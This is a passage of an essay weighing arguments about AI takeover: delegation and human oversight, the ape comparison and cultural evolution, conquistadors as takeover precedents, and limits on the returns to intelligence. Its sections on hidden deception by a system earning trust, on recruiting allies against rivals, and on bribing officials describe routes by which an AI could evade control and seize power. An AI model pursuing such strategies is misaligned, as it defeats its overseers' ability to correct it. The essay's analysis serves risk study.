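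They argue that a system gets that permission by first performing reliably at less important tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, it will be sent back to the workshop long before anyone lets it manage a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. This is nearly true by definition, since it credits the people with whatever the AI contributes. They concede that in chess a human on such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The team still plays superbly, but the human only relays the machine's moves.

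They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, and they give persuasion as an example of one that doesn't. Persuasion matters here because it is a way to gain the trust that Patel describes. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at talking others into acting against their own interests. They also point out that existing tests are weak evidence because the stakes are so low. In one test, the most a listener could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

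Alexander, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replies that someone who had met only the people of one village could not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs, so the best persuaders so far are a poor guide to the limit of persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that they never meant a biological limit, since better tools improve people's performance too. But an AI system might not need to persuade anyone to act against their interests. It could gain a great deal of influence by persuading people to use it, and each use may well be in their interests.

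### How fast people hand over decisions

Alexander wrote the *AI 2027* team's reply. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. The team defends the word "intelligence" much as Alexander did in 2023, but its more important objection is about access.

Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations rarely used modern AI for tasks such as predicting which offenders would commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

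Alexander and his colleagues think these figures describe the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI use spreads. There were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another survey, AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, and in a third, 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Much of this use began without any institution deciding on it.

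Hours of use may be the wrong measure of AI's influence. When the Trump administration announced tariffs in 2025, several news outlets reported that AI might have supplied the formula, because four popular models produced the same odd calculation when asked. The government denies this. If AI did supply the formula, a single conversation would have been enough to affect the trade of most of the world.

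A system can also fail badly and keep its place. Grok, the AI built into the social network X, once called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is some evidence against the theory that systems must earn trust before they get influence, although answering questions on a social network is very different from running a power station.

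These examples show that people readily consult AI, but not that they have given up the final decision. Alexander, a doctor, describes typing in a treatment plan and asking whether the AI can see any problems with it. The doctor still chooses the treatment and can ignore the answer.

The two sides differ most over the military. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret and because it works differently from civilian AI. Alexander and his colleagues consider the armed forces one of the three most important users of AI, alongside governments and the AI companies. They have a point, because an argument that institutions will limit AI's power is incomplete if it leaves out the military.

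### Keeping power while delegating

An official who must approve a thousand AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The official has all the formal authority, but studying the AI would be a better way to predict what the office will do next.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that when a person must approve every action, usually either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods that don't need constant attention, such as audits, monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work.

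Such methods keep people in charge as long as they can tell when something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that how easily people can tell varies a lot between industries. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody knows which company's car it was. Cruise, which had been more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. The harms of social media are much harder to trace to the algorithms that choose what people see, and researchers still argue about them. Competition pushed social media companies to rely on the algorithms more, and regulators were slow to act.

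The harm from many of the decisions that make somebody powerful is hard to detect, like the harm from social media and unlike the harm from bad driving. A bad tariff or a poor choice of ministers does its damage over years, the damage is hard to separate from the effects of other events, and nobody can see how the alternative would have turned out. Officials could follow an AI's advice on such decisions for a long time without discovering that it was slightly worse for them than it looked.

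A system that behaved well only while it was gaining trust would be even harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can look inside the system and use other AI to help. Alexander and his colleagues compare the situation to espionage. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that its own employees might be spies.

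Patel's account of power makes this worry more serious. If power comes from trust and authority, one of the ordinary ways to get it is through a long record of reliable service, which Narayanan and Kapoor would require before giving a system more important work. Meeting their safeguard would therefore also tend to give the system power. That is harmless if the system's aims are good, or if people can withdraw the trust and authority they have given it.

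Taking power back from an AI system gets harder as people come to depend on it. A ministry that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work can still legally switch the AI off, but it would have nobody ready to take over. It could keep some of those staff and have them practise, as airlines do with pilots who mostly fly on autopilot, but it would have to pay for skills it hoped never to need.

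## What the comparison with other species shows

The Swedish studies compare people with other people, who differ far less from one another than any of them differs from a chimpanzee. To show what a really large gap in intelligence does, writers on AI risk turn to other species. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, calls this the "gorilla problem" and notes that gorillas and humans still share almost 98 per cent of their genes. As an argument, it has four steps:

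1. Humans dominate chimpanzees and gorillas.
2. They do so because human brains are more intelligent.
3. Machines could be at least as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes.
4. So machines would dominate humans.

The second step is the doubtful one. A human alone in a forest, without tools or education, would not dominate a chimpanzee, which is stronger and knows where the food is. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because they have rifles, roads and governments, none of which a single person invented. Perhaps the difference came from accumulated culture, the tools, skills and knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. If so, a better brain might not achieve much by itself.

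The comparison also rests on a single case. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and are presumably cleverer, yet leopards still kill them. Cleverer animals don't generally dominate their local ecosystem. Something unusual happened with humans, and one example cannot show whether it could happen again at higher levels of intelligence.

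### The same brains with different tools

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the power people have gained since prehistoric times to tools and knowledge rather than better brains. A reply to their post quotes a stronger claim from David Chapman's book *Better without AI*, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technologies began to accumulate a few thousand years ago.

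Chapman is right about farming and steam engines but overstates the case for earlier periods. People in Africa were making barbed bone points about 89,000 years ago, and people had walked as far as Tasmania by about 34,000 years ago. Chimpanzees have never spread beyond tropical Africa.

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses Tasmania to examine what happens to technology when brains stay the same but fewer people can learn from each other. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, people 7,000 years ago left one bone tool for every three stone ones. By 4,000 years ago they left one for every fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago they left none.

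Henrich, an anthropologist, explains the losses with a model in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but through luck or experiment somebody occasionally does better, and this happens more often when more people try. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

Here α is how far the most common copy falls short of the original, and β is how widely the copies vary. If β is 1 and α is 5, a group needs at least 84 people to avoid losing the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is 8, it needs about 1,700. A population that falls from 5,000 to 1,000 will keep improving at the easy skill while slowly losing the hard one. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which some stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared.

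Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best practitioner. In simulations where children copy only their parents, or where everyone copies the most common behaviour, population size stops mattering. People can also practise more, so a smaller group need not lose a skill just because it has fewer gifted learners.

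The archaeology is uncertain too. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and many archaeologists concluded that the islanders had given up fishing. Henrich acknowledges that the earlier bones may instead have come from the stomachs of seals. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which argues that Tasmanians were still making canoes, clothes and complex stone tools after their isolation. The paper also describes an experiment in which paper planes flew further over successive "generations" when each learner saw one earlier design, but not when learners saw two or four, perhaps because they couldn't keep so many in mind.

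Other evidence favours Henrich. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. Collard later co-wrote the critique of Henrich's model. A computer simulation in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* suggests that contact between groups can preserve complex culture even where people are thinly spread.

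So Tasmania is shaky evidence that population size drives technology. But the case against the second step depends only on the weaker claim that people with the same kind of brain can end up with two dozen tools or several hundred, which neither side disputes.

### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested the second step more directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The children should have been ahead on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on social tasks if humans are specially equipped to learn from each other.

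| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks about the physical world | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at tasks involving objects, but far better at learning from other people. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that this early talent for learning what the group knows later gives humans their other distinctive abilities.

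They also mention the possibility that humans are unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example. The children did better on three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, such as the one with the noise. This interpretation would weaken the cultural explanation, because an ability to work out hidden causes would help with physics and engineering as well as conversation.

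The comparison may not have been fair to the apes. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* reviews studies comparing apes with children and finds that the researchers tested the apes in cages and the children outside them. Many captive apes also lost their mothers young. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, warn against treating the scores of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and that boldness was unrelated to social scores.

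The ages make the result harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so one could equally say that a human toddler already matches a chimpanzee four times its age. Testing the children after their brains had matured would not have solved the problem, because by then they would have been to school.

Being good at social tasks isn't enough to build a civilisation. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on such tasks, as Herrmann and colleagues point out, but dogs have invented nothing.

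### Intelligence outside the brain

In his essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain. In passages that MIRI quotes, he describes a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet thinks people's surroundings limit what they achieve much more than their brains do. He regards each brain as one module in a larger system, civilisation, that has been improving itself for millennia. If he is right, a machine with a superhuman brain could not outpace civilisation by itself.

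Cegłowski makes a similar point in his talk, published on Idle Words, using *Gilligan's Island*, an American sitcom about castaways. One castaway, the Professor, is brilliant enough to make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. Cegłowski adds that if Intel's best chip designers were stuck on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again.

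He is probably right about the chip designers, and the example shows that brains need culture. But chimpanzees on the same island would never make microchips.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding accepts that human brains are special but thinks the comparison with apes is misleading. He argues that two steps separate humans from chimpanzees. Humans acquired symbolic language, and they began to build new technology on top of old. In his view, both were steps from nothing to something, so they can't be repeated. A species that already predicts the motion of the planets, for example, can only predict it slightly better. Vinding also expects people to understand a good deal about any future machine through physics, economics and game theory, whereas chimpanzees understand nothing of human politics.

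Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's reply to Chollet that counts against this. Somebody in 1517 shown the design of a modern air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. People in 1517 already had language and had been improving their tools for thousands of years, so an enormous gap can open after both of Vinding's steps. But culture produced this gap over several centuries, while human brains stayed the same. What matters about AI is how quickly machines could produce another.

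Vinding also uses chess ratings to question how much room there is above the best humans. A beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and perfect play might be worth about 3600. Carlsen at his peak was therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2 per cent, so even this smaller gap could mean losing almost every game.

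### The case for brains

Apes have had plenty of time to accumulate their own culture. Kalan and Tennie report that researchers now accept that all the great apes have cultures, meaning local habits that animals learn from one another. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* argues that the macaques of Koshima, a Japanese island, improved their ways of handling sweet potatoes and wheat over time. Vinding's "nothing" is therefore slightly too strong for monkeys. Still, no other primate has built on such improvements to produce anything like a bow and arrow.

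A fairer test would give apes human culture from birth, and people have come close to doing this. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reviews research on apes that people raised as foster children, taught language or trained to imitate. Researchers disagree about how deeply this changes an ape's mind. According to Kalan and Tennie, contact with humans usually makes apes more curious and better at learning from others. But no ape raised this way has nearly kept up with a human child at school, so the brain must make a large difference to how much culture an animal can absorb. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, children also abandon a solution they have learned for a better one more readily than chimpanzees do. This flexibility would help a species improve its tools as well as preserve them.

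The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks the important difference is the number of neurons. She estimates it by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the reasoning and planning. That is at least twice her estimate for a chimpanzee's cortex, but by her count the human brain is still an ordinary primate brain made larger. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion of them are in the cortex, which would explain why elephants are not cleverer than people despite having larger brains.

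Pilot whales and ravens fit this account badly. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as humans. Ravens have far fewer than apes in the equivalent part of the brain, but *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they do about as well on a similar set of tests. The neuron count may be a reasonable guide among primates, whose brains share a basic design, but a poor one for animals with different brains, and it would be even worse for computers. The whales also suggest that a large cortex may not give much power to an animal without hands or fire.

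Yudkowsky's main reply to Chollet is that arguments against superhuman machines often apply equally well to humans. Chimpanzees, like humans, are part of a larger system and limited by their surroundings, yet humans became much more capable than chimpanzees. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go in three days. Human players learn from teachers and a vast store of recorded games. Even the most talented person could not reinvent all that knowledge alone and then beat a professional, but AlphaGo Zero could. If a machine can surpass everything people have learned about Go, Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why another could not surpass what they have learned about reasoning or doing science.

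Vinding points out in *When Machines Improve Machines* that new machines always come out of an enormous set of existing tools. Vinding therefore rejects the idea that game-playing programs went from nothing to superhuman in a few days, because people had spent decades developing the chips and many years on the algorithms. This is true, but Yudkowsky is asking a different question, which is whether a single system can outdo the stored knowledge of a civilisation in some field, and one system has done so in Go.

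Go is still a poor guide to most of science. A computer can learn Go by playing millions of games against itself, but it can't learn how a new alloy rusts unless somebody makes the alloy and leaves it in the rain. Even in mathematics, where machines have gone beyond the best specialists, they started from what human mathematicians had written.

People who share a culture still differ in what they add to it. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, asks why Einstein, a clerk in a Swiss patent office, discovered special relativity when many physicists had better libraries, more time and cleverer colleagues. His example suggests that individual brains matter a lot once the necessary knowledge is available, and the same must be true of machines that have read everything.

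The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes admit. A change in the brain allowed humans to accumulate culture, which then gave them power over other species. But humans had this brain for most of their history without having that power, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that each further increase in brainpower brings a matching increase in power.

### Machines that start with human culture

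If better brains alone were enough to gain power, a single machine with a much better design could overtake everyone, perhaps within days and in one laboratory. Vinding expects that if power comes from culture instead, progress will be gradual and spread across the economy, because a clever new machine would be only one contributor among many.

AI systems don't have to start where early humans did, which makes the cultural explanation less reassuring. They begin with most of what people have ever written down, a record that took thousands of years to build up. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* observes that someone with modern computers and code in 1950 might not have got far with a language model, because there was no internet for it to learn from.

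Copying may matter even more. In Henrich's formula, α is what a skill loses when one person learns it from another, and an exact copy of a program loses nothing. With α at zero, the formula predicts progress in a group of any size. If accumulated culture made humans powerful, machines that can pass on everything they learn should accumulate it faster than humans did, which is a problem for anyone who cites culture to calm fears about AI.

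The formula also shows what could limit the machines' progress. Identical copies that make identical attempts have no variation, so β is zero as well and nothing improves. Developers could add variety by giving copies different training or different problems. Supplying knowledge that nobody has written down is harder. Henrich notes that even someone watching an expert sees only part of what the expert does, and a written description usually leaves out more. Limited access to laboratories could also slow progress, since a million copies could share an experiment's result instantly but would still have to wait to run the next one.

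As long as machines depend on people to run chip factories and power stations, an AI system that got rid of people would be in much the same position as Cegłowski's castaways.

### Conquests between people with similar brains

Wars between human societies are another test, because neither side has better brains. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, discussed three examples in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the capital of an empire of millions just over two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized some of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in less than a decade.

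Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a moderate lead in technology and cunning can sometimes take over a large region quickly, so an AI system might not need to be vastly superior to do the same. His examples also count against the second step of the comparison with apes. There was no huge gap in intelligence between the two sides, but someone who knew only the results might have inferred one.

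Disease did much of the damage in the Americas. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1520 and killed a large share of its people before the final siege. An epidemic had probably also killed the previous Inca emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. After readers pointed out the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Disease did not help Albuquerque in the same way, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. The Portuguese took harbours there but conquered no great inland empire.

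The invaders also had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and hardly any of them could have developed any of these themselves. They were using what their culture had accumulated, as an AI system would. But these advantages did not guarantee success, and Kokotajlo chose only expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same equipment as Cortés, and four of them survived.

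Cortés also had allies, which Narváez did not. By the final siege of Tenochtitlan he had about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local soldiers, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone, but they then came under Spanish rule for three centuries. An AI system with a modest lead could similarly seek help from people who badly wanted to beat a rival.

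## How much more intelligence could achieve

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque had ordinary human brains, so their conquests cannot show what a mind far beyond the human range could achieve. That depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves with each increase in ability. These returns are high in some activities and close to zero in others, and much of the disagreement about premise 3 is about which kind of activity determines who runs the world.

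### Noughts and crosses, chess and the weather

Two players who avoid mistakes at noughts and crosses always draw. A ten-year-old can learn to avoid them in an afternoon, and after that no opponent, however intelligent, can beat the child.

Chess has much more room for skill. Players have ratings on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player who is rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

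1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players get 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Against the same opponent, the second 400 points are worth far less than the first, because there are hardly any games left to win. But the stronger player can use the surplus to make up for lost material. Suppose that starting without a knight costs as much as losing 600 rating points:

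| Rating lead | Expected score with equal pieces | Expected score without the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.91 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

This is the reasoning behind the claim that Magnus Carlsen could give away a rook and still beat most people. In real chess, how much a missing knight matters depends on the opponent. A beginner will soon lose a piece and even things up, but a strong enough opponent will turn the extra knight into a win every time. Skill can therefore make up for fewer resources only if the side with more of them makes mistakes. Governments and companies make plenty, but some of their moves, such as cutting the power to a data centre, take very little skill.

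Weather forecasts are hard to extend because the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or 20 days. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only 40 days. The real gains would be smaller, since the smallest errors in the atmosphere grow faster than that. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that after about ten days a detailed forecast does worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

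They point out that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance for two opposite reasons. Noughts and crosses is so easy that people already play it perfectly, while predicting next month's weather is so hard that a superintelligence would be bad at it too.

### Levels above the best people

Yudkowsky thinks many people reject superintelligence because they cannot imagine a level above their own. In a 2025 short story, he invents a small-town chess player called Mr Humman, who believes he is in the "top tier". Humman thinks everyone in this tier has learned all the important ideas in chess, so none of them can really be better than the others. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master rated at least 2,400, which by Elo's formula would require a rating of about 2,330. He loses, blames luck and offers to team up with the master so they can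 cover each other's weaknesses. Later he uses the same reasoning to argue that nothing could be more intelligent than a human.

Another character, Tessa, admits that no brain contains a single number for chess skill. But she says that in most positions the stronger player's likely move is better than Humman's, and that ratings work because these many small differences mostly favor the same player. She adds that arguments like Humman's would also prove that he is no smarter than a squirrel.

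One reader objected that chess could have worked differently, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. Each wins half their games, so their ratings would be equal and would imply that every match was even, although anyone who knew the players could name the winner in advance.

The same reader supplied most of the answer. Chess is a finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and every such game has a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors the strategy is to choose at random, and no superintelligence could expect to do better than break even against it. Nobody knows the equivalent strategy for chess, so players can keep getting closer to it. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2020 that many real games are shaped like a spinning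 top, where height is skill and width is the variety of strategies that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top narrows towards its upper end, so these cycles matter less among very strong players.

This supports Yudkowsky's point about chess but applies less well to politics or war, which usually involve more than two sides. Weaker sides can combine against the strongest, as the Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards did against the Aztecs.

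Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to be right about everything. He and Soares apply the test of instrumental efficiency to choices, and epistemic efficiency is its counterpart for beliefs. A system is epistemically efficient relative to people if they can't predict the direction of its errors. It might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun by 10 per cent, but no human could say beforehand whether its estimate would be too high or too low. Share prices are roughly like this for most investors, who know that prices are often wrong but can't make money from knowing it.

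A machine could therefore be hopeless at forecasting next month's weather and still be efficient relative to every meteorologist. Someone who thinks of a clever trick to play on an efficient machine should assume the machine has already considered it. But relative efficiency is only a ranking and doesn't measure how much the better side gains. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence and a competent adult would each be efficient relative to the other, and every game would be a draw.

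### Can a machine plan around chaos?

Heninger and Johnson are more interested in people than in weather. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably impossible to predict, because neurons can behave chaotically, both singly and in small networks. If so, even a superintelligence would struggle to control somebody precisely for long, because it could not always tell how that person would respond to what it said.

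Heninger (2023) uses pinball to show how quickly prediction fails. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. Heninger concludes that this limits how well anyone can play.

A commenter under *you can’t predict a game of pinball* objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, since the calculation covers the ball but leaves out the player. This is a good objection, because expert players keep the ball in play far longer than beginners, even though they can't predict the twelfth bounce either. They can, for example, catch the ball on a raised flipper and hold it still, which removes the accumulated uncertainty before the next shot.

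Much the same is true of planning in general. In the discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader says that a sensible person with a very intelligent adviser would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. For example, a farmer who cannot know when it will rain can build a reservoir. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* applies the point to conflict, arguing that the limits chaos places on a machine would not stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

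Heninger and Johnson accept that averages can be predictable when individual events are not, which is how casinos make money from roulette, but they add that in some chaotic systems the averages also drift unpredictably. So chaos would hurt some plans much more than others. A machine that needed to steer one minister for ten years would probably fail. If it needed only one official in a thousand to accept a bribe, it could approach them all and wait for one to accept.

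### Room for improvement

Grace uses "headroom" for the gap between human performance and the best possible. Forks have very little, because most of a fork's value comes from having prongs and a handle. If today's forks are already 95 per cent as good as a fork can be, no designer could make one twice as good. Headroom is larger where people use clumsy methods, as they did for long multiplication before calculators, or where speed is valuable and thinking takes up most of the time.

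Contests are harder to classify. There is always room to be better than an opponent, but the advantage disappears if the opponent improves too. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. This is reassuring only for people who have equally good AI on their side and can trust it.

Grace also thinks that people confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. About a hundred thousand people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. One of them was the mathematician John von Neumann, whom colleagues considered astonishingly clever even by their standards, and the project still took several years. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might shorten a project like that, but there is no reason to think it could replace the other hundred thousand people.

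In a footnote from 2022, Grace describes an exception. Suppose the hardest mathematical problems that anyone can solve are at level 9. Then no number of human mathematicians could solve a problem at level 10. A machine that can solve it is only slightly better than the best human, but it has already surpassed all of humanity. Something very similar has happened since Grace wrote the footnote.

### Mathematics in 2026

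Mathematicians and AI systems solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in the six months to December 2026, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

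Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that 95 of the 300 most-discussed problems were solved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. Progress over the last six months was roughly fifty times as fast as before, equal to about 25 years at the old rate.

The largest single batch of results came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and that the model produced results on 372 of them. It fully solved 63 per cent of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was doing much more than searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. The paper estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. That is too little to pay for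 thousands of agents working on each problem, so the quality of the model's thinking must have mattered as well as the quantity.

The mathematician Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) suggests that people already had the knowledge to solve two problems that OpenAI's model solved, and lacked only the thinking needed to apply it. Sauer had published a paper that relied on a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of the subject. The same trick appeared in OpenAI's solutions to both problems, which seemed to Sauer as far apart as problems could be. Any specialist could have read the paper and tried the trick on them, but apparently nobody had.

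The model made no progress worth reporting on more than nine-tenths of the problems, at least with that much computing. Mathematicians are adopting AI very quickly, which makes AI's own contribution harder to isolate. Epoch AI found that 25 per cent of new mathematics papers in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, though only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial part of the research.

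Still, these results have made outdated any argument that human experts are already near the limit of what thinking can achieve. The results are evidence about mathematics, where nobody has to wait for a laboratory or ask permission and a result is finished once the proof is right. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster way to calculate Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, but the gain is too small for anyone to adopt it soon. But Aaronson expects some of the new ideas to have practical uses once mathematicians have understood them.

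Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, warns against mistaking a one-time jump for a growth rate. If AI replaced every lawyer by 2030, it could not replace them all again in 2031. Similarly, once machines have solved the problems that mathematicians now care about, somebody will have to find new ones. Davies thinks this is the hardest part of mathematics and expects it to happen at human speed, because people will hardly care about a machine's solution to a problem posed by another machine if they can't understand the problem or the solution.

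That may well describe the future of mathematics as a profession. It is less reassuring about how powerful AI could become, because a system could use new mathematics to break codes even if nobody found the mathematics interesting.

### When thinking has to wait

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* talking about the marginal returns to intelligence. Just as economists ask what one more worker adds to a farm with plenty of workers but too little land, Amodei asks what more intelligence would add to a field of work, and what else would run short once intelligence was plentiful.

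He lists several limits on what more intelligence could achieve. Cells and animals take time to grow, which limits the speed of experiments on them. Some fields lack data. Particle physics has plenty of brilliant theorists, but they need results from accelerators that take decades to build. Some systems are chaotic and therefore hard to predict. Laws and customs prevent people from doing many things that would be technically easy, and the laws of physics make some things impossible.

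Even so, Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. To go ten times as fast, a field has to cut nine-tenths of the time its work now takes. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four spent on thinking and six on trials. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the six years of trials, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Amodei's forecast can therefore be right only if intelligence also shortens steps such as trials.

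He has some reason to think it can. Biologists noticed the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, the gene-editing method, in the 1980s, but nobody realised for about 25 years that the system could edit genes. The delay came mostly from a lack of ideas. Better ideas can also make experiments quicker, for example by showing how to test a treatment on cells in a dish instead of on live animals.

Yudkowsky goes further in his story about Mr Humman, in which Tessa observes that useful steam-engine inventions often came a decade or more after they had become possible. Biologists used to find a protein's shape by growing crystals of it and firing X-rays at them, whereas DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shape from the DNA in moments. Another AI model has written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked at the first attempt.

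Both advances also depended on experiments. AlphaFold learned from more than a hundred thousand protein structures that scientists had measured over about fifty years. Intelligence narrowed the search for working viruses to a tiny fraction of the possible genomes, but the researchers still had to make and test around 300 candidates to find 16 that worked.

Only some of these limits would apply to a hostile machine. A company that obeys the law has to wait for regulators, ethics committees and volunteers for clinical trials. A system that ignored the law would not, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set. Estimates of how fast AI will help medicine are a poor guide to how fast it could do harm, because a medicine's developer has to spend years showing that it is safe, a step that making a weapon doesn't require.

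Acquiring power also requires other people's cooperation, and extra intelligence would help to get it only as far as it helped to persuade, pay or frighten them.

### Machines that improve machines

Premise 4, the claim that machines could pull ahead faster than people can respond, depends on the returns to intelligence in AI research. If those returns are high, machines could gain ability quickly and then use it everywhere else. Grace observes that a feedback loop need not be fast. Technology has helped people improve technology for centuries without an explosion.

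The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case for doubt in his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Economists have calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another reason is that ability tends to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce linear improvements.

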